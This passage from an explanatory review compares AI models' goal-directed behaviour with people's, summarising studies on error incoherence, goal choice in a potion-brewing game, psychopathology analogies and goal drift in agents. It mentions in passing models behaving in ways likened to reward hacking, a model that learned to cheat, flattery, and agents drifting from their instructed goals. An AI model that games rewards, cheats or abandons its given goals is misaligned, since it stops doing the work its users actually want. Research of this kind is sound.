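| Model | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
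| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Never | Always | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| B | Half the time | Half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A and B fail equally often, but only A always fails in the same way. C has the least error but the highest incoherence, because a model that usually passes a test can fail it only occasionally. A model with high incoherence therefore need not behave erratically overall.

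Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety, though they didn't test every model on every task. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder tasks need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent even though they succeeded about as often. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

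In a separate experiment, researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The larger networks seemed to learn where to go before they learned to keep going there reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This conclusion depends on their choice of tasks. They think the objectives in their tasks had no serious flaws, and they worry that bias would dominate if an objective were badly specified. The CoinRun agent and the model that learned to cheat are closer to the case of a badly specified objective. The models Hägele and colleagues tested also date from 2025, and later ones can work on much longer tasks.

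The same work also compares AI models with humans, but only through a survey of opinions. Four people drew up a list of 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by how well a single set of goals explains what they do. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. To measure human error-incoherence directly, researchers would have to give people the same problem many times, and people would remember their earlier answers.

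High variance across repeated attempts at one task is also not evidence for the heuristic-bundle model, which predicts inconsistency between different situations. A person or program that follows fixed local rules can respond identically every time the same situation comes up, as the beetles did with their bottles.

### Choosing a goal

In nearly all these experiments, someone else had chosen the goal. For *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues gave language models a game in which 175 people had already chosen their own goals. Players can brew six potions. On each turn, they pick a potion, then choose its ingredients in order, and learn whether the recipe was right. Potions take two or four ingredients, and some recipes contain clues to others. After a short practice, players have 144 free turns, then a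 surprise test on all six potions and two new ones. Nobody earned extra money or course credit for learning the recipes, so people who tried to learn them did so largely out of interest.

Molinaro and colleagues ran a text version 50 times with each of five models. Four were general-purpose: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5. The fifth, Centaur, was trained on data from psychology experiments.

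| Measure | People's average | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct recipes on free turns | 40% | Higher for Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen3, lower for Claude and Centaur |
| Correct recipes in the surprise test | 64% | Nearly perfect for Gemini, lower for most others |
| Correct recipes for the new potions | 15% | Near the human level for Gemini, lower for most others |
| Choosing a two-ingredient potion | 61% | Similar for Gemini and Centaur, higher for the rest |
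| Choosing the same potion as on the last turn | 54% | Fairly similar for Gemini, lower for Centaur, higher for the rest |

People tended to learn one recipe after another and then cycle through them as if practising. GPT-5 and Qwen3 often found an easy recipe and brewed it repeatedly, which explains why they did well on the free turns and then worse in the test. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, since the models kept collecting positive feedback that nobody had told them to maximise. Another possibility is that the models treated a request to brew a potion as a request to succeed at it, while people understood that they were free to explore.

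People also searched more systematically than the models. Many tried the first ingredient with the second, then the first with the third, and so on, so they only had to remember their place in the sequence. They did this about 13 times on average, and no model searched in a similar way. Models have less need of this method because they can reread all their earlier attempts, but the difference remained when the researchers limited how much of its history each model could see.

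The main differences persisted when the researchers asked models to reason step by step, told them to act as the student participants, or replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words. Reasoning raised the models' scores on the free turns and made GPT-5's score on the new potions similar to people's. Claude did much better with the acrobatic moves, so its low scores partly reflect the potion story. The conclusions stayed the same when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original online game through a computer interface.

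Runs of one model were also much more alike than people were, as expected from copies of the same network. Even a model with an average human score therefore could not reproduce the variation among the 175 people. In a different game, which measured how persistently players stay with a goal, most models also differed from people, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar biases to theirs. At least one model can therefore resemble people both in which goals it picks and in how long it keeps them, though the data do not show whether it does so for the same reasons.

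### Bodies, text and prompts

A language model has no hunger, thirst or store of energy that its behaviour has to protect, so it has no equivalent of the bodily changes that altered what dieters and salt-deprived rats wanted. Its inclinations can still vary with the situation, but mostly through changes in the text it is given.

Because AI systems are trained on human text, their similarities to people are hard to interpret. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, discuss an experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about a traumatic event and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. The model might have had a state resembling anxiety, or it might have given the answers that people in its training text would give. Schulz and Scheuber checked 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines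 or produced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out the second explanation.

Training on human writing also makes it hard to tell what a language model's behavior shows about motivation. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 psychological tasks, including the two-stage game that Daw and colleagues used to separate model-free from model-based learning, and found signs of model-based choice. Many articles describe that game and how people play it, so GPT-3 may have partly reproduced its training text. The CoinRun agent was not trained on text, so human writing cannot explain its error, although it is also a far simpler system. Schulz and Scheuber recommend producing states in a machine through the consequences of its own actions, without text that describes the expected result.

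Language models also get many of their goals from prompts. This makes them more like laboratory volunteers, who press keys because a researcher asked them to, than like Wiles or a couple who want a child. A goal from a prompt can fade. *Technical Report* (2025), on goal drift in language model agents, describes tests in which agents pursued a different goal for a while before they were due to return to the one in their instructions. The longer they spent on the different goal, the further they drifted from their instructions. The goals they stated at the end drifted too. When the switch of goals was the only pressure on them, the agents that drifted nearly always described their goal as a mixture of the two.

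People in the fishing and restaurant games had the opposite problem and stayed with their first goal too long. But the two sets of tests differ in too many ways to show that people are more committed to their goals than the agents are. The people had chosen their goals and stayed with them for minutes, while the agents had been given theirs and then told to work on something else. A fair comparison would give both the same game, with some players choosing a goal and others receiving one.

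The comparison with supernormal stimuli has a similar gap. Experimenters could reward a network for responding to one disc and not to another, as in peak-shift experiments, and then test the network and people on discs that neither had seen. This would be more informative than comparing people's taste for ice cream with a chatbot's tendency to flatter, because the experimenters would know what each learner had experienced.

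Outcome devaluation would be especially useful for the mechanism question. An experimenter could train an agent to press a button for tokens, switch off its learning, and tell it that the tokens were now worthless. If the agent kept pressing when no more tokens arrived, and did so more after longer training, it would show the pattern that de Wit and colleagues failed to find in people. The closest human version is the game in which researchers announced that gold or diamonds would now reduce players' earnings, since devaluing M&Ms by having participants eat until they are full would not work with a language model.
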